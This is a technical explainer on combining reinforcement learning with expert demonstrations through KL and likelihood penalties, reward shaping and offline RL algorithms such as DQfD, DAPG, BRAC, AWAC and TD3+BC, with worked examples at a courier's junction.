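# Regularising reinforcement learning toward expert demonstrations

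## How does penalising departures from demonstrations differ from obeying them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward that its designers have tied to good outcomes, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns more. In imitation learning, the agent instead copies demonstrations by someone who can already do the task. Trial and error can take a very long time, especially where rewards are rare, and an agent that only copies cannot find out where its teacher went wrong.

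One way to combine reward with demonstrations is to let the agent pursue reward while penalising it for departing from what the expert did. Statisticians call this kind of penalty a regulariser. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical study of the combination, describes fitting a policy to the expert's recorded actions, then running reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from that policy.

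An agent that obeys demonstrations does what the expert did, whatever the reward. Penalising departures also pushes the agent toward the expert's actions, but the penalty is finite, so the agent will depart from them when the extra reward is large enough. The designers set the size of the penalty through a single number, the penalty weight λ.

### States, policies and compounding errors

At each step, the agent picks an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) defines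 these terms and states the usual assumption that the expert's policy is optimal, so no other policy has a higher expected return.

For example, a courier might cross a city every morning. The state is the junction where the courier stands, the action is the next turn, and the return might be the number of minutes saved. A demonstration is a record of the junctions the courier reached and the turns they took. It usually contains no rewards.

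Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use such a record. It treats imitation as supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the right answers, and picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Training is stable and takes little computation, but errors can compound once the clone starts to act. A wrong turn takes it to a street that the courier never drove, where it has no examples to go by and is more likely to make another wrong turn.

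*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the cost of this drift. Suppose a clone errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The clone's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If a clone errs once in a thousand decisions and an episode lasts a hundred, it would average 0.1 mistakes per episode if its mistakes stayed isolated, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Ross and Bagnell had earlier constructed a problem in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so a tighter proof cannot remove the quadratic growth.

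The penalty needs one more ingredient, a way of measuring how far one policy is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and the order matters a great deal. Suppose that at one junction the courier takes the main road on 90% of mornings and a back street on 10%, while a second driver always takes the back street. With the second driver first, the divergence is log(1/0.1), about 2.3. With the courier first it is infinite, because the courier sometimes does a thing to which the second driver gives no probability at all.

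### The objective and its one-step solution

In its general form the penalised objective is:

maximise (expected return) − λ · (distance from the expert).

Much of the later work uses the reverse-KL penalty, λ · KL(π ‖ π₀), as the distance. Here π is the policy the agent is learning and π₀ is the reference policy, a fixed policy that usually comes from behaviour cloning. In a task with many steps, the penalty applies at every state the agent itself visits. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) writes this version as a sum over the episode of r(s, a) − λ · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s)), where the dot stands for all the actions available in state s.

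With a single decision to make, the problem has an exact answer, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Write r(a) for the reward of action a. The objective is

Σ π(a) · r(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

Since r(a) equals λ · log exp(r(a)/λ), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−λ · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / [π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)] ).

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution over actions. It only fails to sum to one. Call its sum Z, and let q(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z. The objective then becomes

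λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals q. So the best policy is q itself:

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z.

The learned probability of an action is its probability under the expert multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories and notes that it is mathematically the same argument that justifies variational inference, a standard technique for approximating probability distributions. In a task with many steps, the same formula applies at each state, except that the action's long-run value, which counts later rewards and penalties, replaces its immediate reward.

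### A choice between two roads

At the junction, the expert takes the main road 90% of the time. If the main road earns reward 0 and the back street earns reward 1, the formula gives the learned probability of taking the back street as 0.1 · exp(1/λ) / (0.9 + 0.1 · exp(1/λ)).

| Penalty weight λ | Learned probability of the back street |
|---|---|
| grows without limit | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
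| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| approaches 0 | approaches 1 |

At one extreme the agent is a clone of the courier, and at the other the courier might as well not have existed. In between the agent mixes, and the mixing is optimal for the objective as written. At λ = 0.5, copying the courier exactly scores 0.10, the expected reward with no penalty. Always taking the back street scores 1 − 0.5 × 2.30, or about −0.15, which is worse. The learned mixture scores about 0.25. (A penalty built on the likelihood of the demonstrated actions gives different numbers for the same λ.)

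If the courier had instead never taken the back street, π₀ would be zero there, and multiplying it by any exponential would still give zero. A policy that took the back street even occasionally would have infinite KL divergence from π₀, so the penalty would rule it out for every positive λ, however small. The penalty for a departure is finite only if the reference policy gives that action some probability.

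Practical systems rarely encounter a probability of exactly zero, since the reference policy is estimated from a limited record. For problems with finitely many states, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses a smoothed clone, which adds one to the count of each action before computing the proportions. If the record holds ten mornings at the junction, all on the main road, the smoothed clone gives the back street a probability of 1/12. With a thousand mornings, it gives 1/1002. At λ = 0.25, the penalised agent would take the back street 83% of the time with the shorter record and about 5% with the longer one. A longer record of the same habit therefore increases the penalty for breaking it, even if λ stays the same. At a junction that appears nowhere in the record, the smoothed clone gives every turn the same probability, so the penalty pulls the agent toward choosing at random.

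### The reference policy as a prior

The one-step solution has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result to give an updated belief, called the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made this reading explicit for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence from the reward, and the learned policy is the posterior.

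The courier's prior odds of taking the back street are 1 to 9. At λ = 0.25 the reward multiplies the first figure by exp(4), about 55, and odds of 55 to 9 are a probability of 0.86. At λ = 1 the multiplier is only 2.7, so the back street remains the less likely choice. A large enough reward, relative to λ, can outweigh any preference of the expert's unless the expert gives an option zero probability. Evidence of zero also rules an option out, whatever its prior. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse, where the evidence is zero for any text that contains a curse and one for any other, so every text with a curse ends up with probability zero.

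Korbak and colleagues were interested in a problem that has little to do with whether the expert is right. A language model that maximises reward alone ends up putting all its probability on the single text that scores highest, or on a few that tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward were perfect and the search exhaustive. A courier can always take the best road, but a system that is supposed to write varied prose fails if it always produces the same text. The prior prevents this by keeping every text that was plausible before training somewhat plausible afterwards. They also argue, though it doesn't follow from the formula alone, that KL-penalised training works because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Part of their evidence is a method that reverses the order of the KL divergence and performs comparably,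 even though it no longer counts as reinforcement learning.

The analogy with Bayesian inference is loose. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the terms "generalized Bayes update" and pseudo-likelihood, and the qualifiers mark a real difference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines the strength of the evidence, and the prior matters less as data accumulate. Here the designers set the strength of the evidence by choosing λ. A thousand more trips down the back street give the agent a more exact estimate of its reward, but they don't change the ratio r/λ, so the learned probability stays the same. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing settings like λ.

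### Giving the expert more authority

Pure behaviour cloning uses no reward, so the expert's choices are final. It corresponds to the top row of the table, where λ grows without limit. Two other methods also defer to the expert, and each corrects the compounding errors in a different way.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to address the T²ε problem. It requires the expert to remain available during training. The first round trains a clone on the expert's own trajectories. In each later round, the current clone acts, the expert gives the right action for every state the clone reached, and the algorithm adds these corrections to the data and retrains on all of it. After several rounds, the data cover the states the clone actually reaches, including those that result from its mistakes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues,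 2026) presents DAgger as a prominent remedy for covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the training data and those the clone meets when it acts.

The guarantee improves accordingly, with extra cost growing as u·T·ε, where u bounds how much a single wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert, and it beat earlier methods on both. The expert is still the standard, so a DAgger-trained courier drives like the expert even after a wrong turn, and still takes the main road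 nine times in ten.

Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function that explains the expert's choices, then trains a policy on that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the appeal with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection but has no guidance at intersections the expert never visited. An inferred reward might capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, which the robot can apply anywhere.

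Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, though. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration but gives no information about the expert's goals. Each algorithm therefore adds its own criterion. Apprenticeship learning finds a policy whose average features (such as time on fast roads or number of stops) match the expert's, which guarantees nearly equal performance under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features with suitably bounded weights. Other methods match the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair over an episode. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that reproduces the expert's average features. In a deterministic environment, this makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential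 of its inferred reward.

That last formula looks like the one-step solution without the reference policy. If the features distinguish the two roads at the junction, the formula implies that a 90-to-10 split makes the main road worth log 9, about 2.2, more than the back street. An agent maximising that inferred reward would take the main road every morning. The penalised agent also starts from the courier's preference for the main road, but weighs it against a separate reward, which here favours the back street.

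### Giving the expert less

Demonstrations can also serve only to get an agent started. The simplest way is to train a clone of the expert and use it as the initial policy for reinforcement learning, with no expert term in the objective (λ = 0). The agent behaves sensibly early on, so it finds reward sooner, but nothing draws it back to the expert later.

Another method puts demonstrations into the replay buffer, the store of past experience that many algorithms learn from repeatedly. There they serve as extra data about the effects of actions. In principle this gives the expert no authority over the final policy, because the agent still maximises the same quantity. In practice, the agent needs a reward for each stored step, and demonstrations usually lack rewards. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* notes that these methods generally also add a supervised imitation loss. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti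 (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, object that keeping demonstrations in the buffer permanently amounts to assuming that they are optimal and can bias the learned policy. Their objection is strongest when the agent's value estimates are rough and depend on the mix of data. One method they mention, SQIL, gives every demonstrated step a reward of +1, so the buffer defines the agent's objective as well as supplying data.

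### When the expert errs

Suppose that the reward is right and the expert is wrong, as at the junction. The best policy takes the back street every morning and earns 1. At λ = 0.25 the penalised agent earns 0.86, even with unlimited training, because the penalty has changed which policy is optimal.

Wu and colleagues object that a common penalty for continuous actions biases the agent toward the expert's action even when a different action is better. This penalty subtracts from the reward β times the squared difference between the agent's action and the demonstrated one. Suppose the ideal steering angle is 1, the expert's is 0, and the reward falls by the square of the distance from the ideal. The penalised optimum is then 1/(1 + β), so with β = 1 the agent steers halfway between the expert's angle and the ideal, and with any positive β it falls short of the ideal. The squared penalty also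 works badly when demonstrations disagree. If an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, an agent that can output only one action is pulled toward the average, which is straight ahead. One repair is to shrink β to zero during training. Wu and colleagues accept that this eventually removes the bias, but note that designers must then choose how fast β shrinks.

Potential-based reward shaping, which goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, adds guidance without changing the optimal policy, and this is provable. Shaping means giving an agent extra reward to steer its learning, and careless shaping can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use the example of a bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100,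 and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. The bicycle keeps the bonus when it circles back, so it earns more by riding in circles forever than by reaching the goal. In experiments by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving toward the goal circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The cure is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay for each move from s to the next state s′ the difference

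F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state of higher potential adds to the reward, and moving back subtracts the same amount. Without discounting, these changes cancel over an episode, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. *EvIL* (2024), a paper on imitation learning, adjusts the final step so that these cancel too, which leaves every policy's return unchanged.

With discounting, the proof uses Q-values. The optimal Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action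 remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than such shaping or multiplication by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look best.

Adding the reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to changing the reward to r(s, a) + λ · log π₀(a|s) − λ · log π(a|s). The middle term lowers the reward for actions that the expert seldom takes. These reductions do not cancel over an episode, so the optimal policy changes.

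Demonstrations can supply the potential instead. *D-Shape* (2022) rewards progress along the path of a single demonstration, which may be poor and record only states, without changing the best policy for the task. However, a potential that depends only on states cannot express the courier's preference at the junction when the episode ends after one step, because it adds the same constant to both actions.

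Wu and colleagues wanted that expressiveness and let the potential depend on the action as well, deriving it from a generative model of the demonstrations. The guarantee then no longer holds automatically. Suppose the expert is right, with reward 1 on the main road and 0 on the back street, and take log π₀ as the potential. The shaped Q-values are about 1.1 for the main road and 2.3 for the back street, so an agent that picks the larger one chooses the back street. It has to add the potential back before it chooses, which restores 1 and 0. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a similar difficulty: Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward bonus into potential form in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues instead shrank the bonus until it vanished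 by the end of training.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why the invariance holds and what its drawback is. It compares two learners with the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. Both make identical updates throughout, and they behave identically under almost every common rule for choosing actions. Potential-based shaping is thus equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. A bad potential can still slow learning greatly, because learners whose initial values are too low may need exponentially long to find a goal even once.

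### What each approach takes for granted

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* assumes that the expert's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount, and states this as an inequality. Other methods also rely on some assumption about the expert, but few state it so explicitly.

| Approach | About the expert | About the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Acts well, and the record covers the states that the clone will reach | Needs none |
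| DAgger | Acts well, is available during training, and can recover from the learner's mistakes | Needs none |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Acts nearly optimally for some reward that the chosen features can express | Unknown; an added criterion has to single it out |
| Fixed KL penalty | Is right often enough to deserve a standing charge, and gives some probability to every action worth taking | Available and informative, on a scale that suits λ |
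| Starting point or extra data | Reaches useful parts of the task | Correct, since it alone determines the final policy |
| Potential-based shaping | Gives a helpful ranking of states; errors cost only time | Correct, since it alone determines the final policy |

The approaches in the last two rows depend more heavily than the penalty does on the stated reward being correct. An approach that guarantees the optimum of the stated reward does so even when that reward is faulty, and the expert's habits then offer no lasting protection.

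The remark about scale in the fourth row applies only to the penalty. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem unchanged, but the penalised solution depends on the ratio r/λ. If the reward for the back street is 2 instead of 1, an agent with λ = 0.5 takes it 86% of the time instead of 45%, the same change as halving λ would produce. The penalty weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rewards.

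## How do the main algorithms compute the penalty?

At the courier's junction, a few lines of algebra gave the exact best policy because there were only two actions and the expert's probabilities were known. A robot hand with 24 joints has far more possible actions, and the expert's probabilities are unknown. Practical algorithms therefore represent the policy with a neural network, use a finite record of what the expert did, and estimate long-run values during training. How they compute the penalty affects both the final behaviour and the speed of learning.

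### A margin for the expert's action

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the Q-value of each action and then picks the action with the largest estimate. It has no action probabilities to compare with the expert's. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, therefore compared Q-values. Their algorithm, DQfD, adds this loss at every demonstrated state:

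J = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the expert's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero when the value of the expert's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action. If the courier took the main road and the network assigns a value of 0 to the main road and 1 to the back street, the loss is 1.8.

DQfD combines this margin loss with two temporal-difference losses, which pull each Q-value toward the rewards that followed plus the estimated value of the state reached. One loss looks one step ahead and the other looks ten. A fourth term discourages large network weights. The margin matters most during pre-training, before the agent has acted. Demonstrations usually show the outcome of only one action in each state, so the data don't determine the Q-values of the other actions. Ordinary Q-learning uses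 the largest Q-value in the next state to compute its target, so an arbitrary high value can spread to the Q-values of earlier states. The margin loss counters this by keeping the Q-values of untried actions below that of the expert's action.

After 750,000 pre-training updates, the agent starts to play and adds its own experience to the replay buffer alongside the demonstrations. New experience never overwrites the demonstrations, and the margin loss still applies to them at full weight. The temporal-difference losses need rewards, so Hester and colleagues logged the game's rewards while a human played. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) kept the margin loss but trained the agent on a reward learned from human judgements.

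Because the margin acts on Q-values, it distorts the agent's estimates of what actions are worth. Suppose the courier always takes the main road, which earns 0, while the agent has found on its own trips that the back street earns 1. Training draws equally on the courier's trips and the agent's. With DQfD's weights, and leaving out the small penalty on network size, the total loss is lowest when the main road is valued at 0.25 and the back street at 0.75. The agent still takes the back street, but the gap between the two values has halved. If the back street earned only 0.4, the values would be 0.25 and 0.15, and the agent would stay with the courier's choice. In this example, the back street has to be better by more than 0.5 before the agent switches.

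Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A human played each game three to twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. On 41 games, DQfD scored higher over the first million steps of play than the same kind of Q-learning without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the best human demonstration on 14 games, while pure imitation scored below the demonstrator on every game.

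Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly on the two games tested, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. On the same games, two methods that only put the demonstrations into the replay buffer did worse than both DQfD and a variant with a different supervised loss. So adding a supervised term seems to help more than adding the data alone, although this is based on only two games.

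### Demonstration likelihood in the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. They raise the log-probability of each action the agent tried in proportion to its advantage A(s, a), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, added a second sum to this gradient:

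g = Σ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) over the agent's own steps + Σ ∇ log π(a|s) · w over the demonstrated steps.

The second sum is the gradient of w times the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, so it implements a demonstration-likelihood penalty with weight w. Their method, DAPG (demonstration augmented policy gradient), starts from a clone of the expert and then sets the weight at iteration k to

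w = 0.1 · 0.95^k · (largest advantage in the agent's current data).

The last factor scales the penalty with the rewards, which a fixed λ cannot do. The middle factor halves the weight about every 13 or 14 iterations. Rajeswaran and colleagues reasoned that the expert's actions are at least as good as the agent's early in training, but that continuing to pull the agent toward them would bias it once it had become comparably good.

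The hammering task shows most clearly why the demonstrations are worth keeping after cloning. The cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations contain good information about hitting nails, but the agent can use it only after it has learned to hold the hammer properly.

The experiments used a simulated five-fingered hand, 25 demonstrations per task, and a reward only for completing the task. Without demonstrations, the agent earned that reward too rarely to learn any task except repositioning a pen, so in the main comparison the agent without demonstrations received a hand-designed reward that also credited intermediate steps.

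| Task | DAPG, reward for success only | No demonstrations, hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an object to a target | 5.8 hours | 98 hours |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 hours | 50 hours |
| Opening a door | 4.7 hours | 16 hours |
| Repositioning a pen | 3.3 hours | 96 hours |

The figures are simulated robot time until 90% of attempts succeed. Rajeswaran and colleagues described the speed-up on moving an object as almost 30 times, but the ratio calculated from their hours is 17. For the pen, the ratio is 29. The pen demonstrations came from a program that had already trained for many iterations on a hand-designed reward, because people found the task hard to demonstrate in virtual reality without a sense of touch. The 3.3 hours for the pen don't include that program's training. It is also unclear from the hours how much of the benefit came from starting from a clone and how much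 from the extra gradient term, since the plain learner had neither. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used the same gradient on physical robot hands.

### A reverse-KL penalty toward a clone

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards and cannot try actions itself. The penalty then serves a different purpose, which is to keep the agent close to actions whose consequences the data cover. Without it, a network that estimates Q-values will overestimate some actions missing from the record, and a policy that maximises those estimates will choose those actions. An agent that could try them would soon discover the error. The penalty therefore makes sense even if the record comes from a mediocre policy.

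Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put several such methods into one framework, BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic). An actor-critic algorithm has a critic, which estimates Q-values, and an actor, which is the policy. BRAC first clones the record to get the reference policy π₀. The actor then maximises

Q(s, a) − λ · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s)),

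with a drawn from π. The critic can carry the same penalty, in which case it learns to predict

r + γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − λ · KL(π(·|s′) ‖ π₀(·|s′)) ].

The algorithm estimates the KL divergence by sampling an action from the actor and computing log π − log π₀, so it needs the clone's probability for actions that the expert may never have taken.

When the penalty is in both the actor and the critic, which the framework calls a value penalty, Q-values include the penalties for future departures. This matches the objective that sums reward and penalty over the whole episode. When the penalty is only in the actor, the agent accounts for the current departure but not later ones. For example, a courier choosing an unfamiliar street that leads to five more unfamiliar turns would count only the choice of street.

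The data came from partially trained policies, usually with added noise, on four simulated walking and running robots. Each robot had five datasets of a million steps each. On the two-legged Walker2d, the value penalty with KL divergence achieved returns of 2,907 to 3,261. Policies cloned from the data achieved 1,092 to 1,334, and the same kind of actor-critic algorithm with no penalty for departing from the data achieved 109 to 214. Wu and colleagues found the value penalty slightly better than the actor-only version, but more sensitive to its settings. Replacing KL with other divergences made little consistent difference. They chose the settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a truly offline agent could not do. The learned Q-values were a poor guide to which settings worked.

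BRAC looks much weaker on data from experts. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) collected scores on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot-control data on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. On the three expert datasets, BRAC with an actor-only penalty scored 3.8, 6.6 and −0.2, while plain cloning scored 105, 112 and 56. Fujimoto and Gu took the BRAC figures from earlier reports instead of rerunning the algorithm, so its settings may partly explain the low scores. Still, an algorithm with a penalty for leaving the expert should not do that much worse than the expert's clone. The numerical behaviour of the penalty may be one cause. *FOCAL* (2020) reports very large negative Q-values when the penalty is in the critic, and *BRAC+* (2021) proves that Q-values can diverge even with a penalised policy update.

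### Why the direction of the divergence matters

DAPG's penalty is also a KL divergence, but in the opposite order to BRAC's, which puts the learned policy first. The average of −log π(a|s) over the expert's actions equals KL(expert ‖ π), called the forward KL, plus the expert's entropy, which the agent cannot change.

The junction shows the effect. The courier takes the main road, which earns 0, on 90% of mornings, and the back street earns 1. If p is the agent's probability of taking the back street, the demonstration-likelihood objective is

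p + λ · [ 0.9 · log(1 − p) + 0.1 · log p ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 0.9λ/(1 − p) + 0.1λ/p = 0, and multiplying through by p(1 − p) turns this into

p² − (1 − λ)p − 0.1λ = 0.

If the courier never takes the back street, the objective is p + λ · log(1 − p), and the solution is p = 1 − λ for any λ below 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Reverse KL, courier takes back street 10% | Likelihood, courier takes back street 10% | Reverse KL, courier never takes it | Likelihood, courier never takes it |
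|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last two columns differ most. A reverse-KL penalty grows when the agent favours actions the expert would be unlikely to take, and it is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference policy. A likelihood penalty depends instead on how probable the agent makes the expert's demonstrated actions, so a new action increases it only by taking probability away from them.

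The same distinction explains why the second and third columns cross. The likelihood penalty goes to infinity as the probability of taking the main road approaches zero, so the agent always keeps some probability there, roughly 0.9λ when λ is small. Under reverse KL, that probability shrinks exponentially as 1/λ grows. At λ = 0.1, the likelihood agent still takes the main road on about 9% of mornings and the reverse-KL agent on about 0.04%. Reverse KL with a small weight therefore suppresses a bad but common expert habit more strongly. However, only the likelihood penalty lets the agent adopt the best action if the expert never tried it, although smoothing the cloned policy softens this restriction on reverse KL.

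The direction of the KL divergence also matters when actions are continuous. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the agent's steering angles must follow a single bell curve. Like the squared penalty on actions, forward KL centres the curve on the obstacle, because the curve has to cover both sides. Reverse KL lets the curve settle on one side, because it does not require the agent to do everything the expert did.

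The two penalties also usually apply at different states. The likelihood penalty covers only states in the demonstrations, so an agent incurs no penalty on a street that they don't include. An online reverse-KL penalty applies at every state the agent visits, including streets where the clone's predictions are unreliable. BRAC is an intermediate case because it trains offline. Its agent visits no states, so the algorithm evaluates the penalty on recorded ones.

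### Reweighting the record instead of cloning it

A reverse-KL penalty needs a clone that gives sensible probabilities, and such a clone is hard to keep up to date while the agent keeps learning by acting. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measured this on a simulated running robot. As new experience mixed with the old record, the clone fitted the data less and less well. An offline method that relied on such a clone did well at first and then improved very slowly.

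AWAC (advantage weighted actor-critic) gets the effect of the penalty without the clone. It starts from the same problem, maximising advantage while limiting KL(π ‖ π₀), and its exact solution is the one from the junction, with the advantage in place of the reward:

π*(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp( A(s, a)/λ ).

A neural network cannot usually equal π* exactly, so the algorithm looks for the closest network, and it measures closeness with forward KL. This choice removes the clone. Forward KL requires an average over actions drawn from π*, but π* is just the record's own distribution times a factor that the critic can compute. So the algorithm draws actions from the record, weights them, and maximises

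Σ log π(a|s) · exp( A(s, a)/λ ).

This is behaviour cloning with some examples weighted more heavily than others. At λ = 0.5, each recorded trip down the back street counts exp(2), or about 7.4, times as much as a trip down the main road. The back street then gets 0.74 of a total weight of 1.64, or 45%, the same share as under the reverse-KL penalty. If the record contains no back-street trips, reweighting leaves the back street at zero.

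In AWAC, however, the reference policy is defined by the replay buffer, which keeps taking in the agent's own experience. The reference policy therefore shifts toward the agent's recent behaviour. The expert's behaviour shapes the policy early in training, and its influence then fades without a decay schedule.

Nair and colleagues tested AWAC on three of the simulated hand tasks from the DAPG experiments. They used the 25 demonstrations plus 500 further attempts by a clone, and a stricter reward given only for success. AWAC solved the pen task in 120,000 steps, about 20 minutes of robot time, and learned much faster than DAPG. Most of the other methods failed the door and object-moving tasks in the time allowed. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes from these comparisons that, after offline training on suboptimal data, AWAC improves significantly more with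 online practice than BRAC does. Nair and colleagues admit that choosing how strongly to constrain the agent to the recorded data can still be difficult.

### Matching where the agent goes

All the penalties so far compare actions, state by state. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, compared occupancy measures instead, that is, how often the agent and the expert visit each state-action pair. Their method, POfD, builds on generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. A classifier D looks at a state-action pair and estimates the probability that it came from the agent and not from the expert. The agent then maximises its return under the modified reward

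r(s, a) − λ · log D(s, a).

D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the agent. The extra term is zero when D is 1, and it gives the agent a bonus of 0.69λ when D is ½. The bonus is larger for pairs that the expert visits more often than the agent does. The agent and the classifier train in turns. As the agent becomes more like the expert, the classifier must rely on subtler differences, and the bonus for any given pair changes. Kang and colleagues describe this as dynamic reward shaping. It isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

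With a perfectly trained classifier, the procedure penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and unlike either KL it is never infinite. Moving from a perfect match with the expert to no overlap at all costs at most 2λ · log 2, about 1.39λ. At the junction, where an episode is a single decision and the occupancy measure is just the policy, an agent whose expert never takes the back street would take it with probability

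p = 1 − 1/( exp(1/λ) − 1 ),

which is 0.42, 0.84 and 0.98 at λ = 1, 0.5 and 0.25. These figures are higher than those in the earlier table partly because the penalty itself is smaller, so the same λ does not mean the same strictness.

Comparing occupancy helps more in longer tasks. A lost agent earns bonuses for returning to streets the expert used, even if the demonstrations never show how to return from where it got lost. Neither a likelihood penalty nor a clone provides that guidance by itself. However, the agent has to act in the environment throughout training, and its reward keeps changing. Kang and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks with rare rewards, even when the demonstrations were few and imperfect.

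### Learning from logs alone

After several years of increasingly elaborate offline algorithms, Fujimoto and Gu asked how little was enough. They took TD3, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single action π(s), and changed the actor's objective to

c · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. Their paper calls the multiplier c by the letter λ, so their λ rises as the penalty weakens, the opposite of the penalty weight here. They set c to 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so that, as in DAPG, the balance does not depend on the units of reward. Apart from rescaling the state measurements, this is the whole of TD3+BC.

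The squared distance between π(s) and the demonstrated action a is a simplified demonstration-likelihood penalty. It equals −log π(a|s), up to constants, when the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centred on π(s). *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes TD3+BC as the version of the BRAC framework with a squared-error penalty in the actor.

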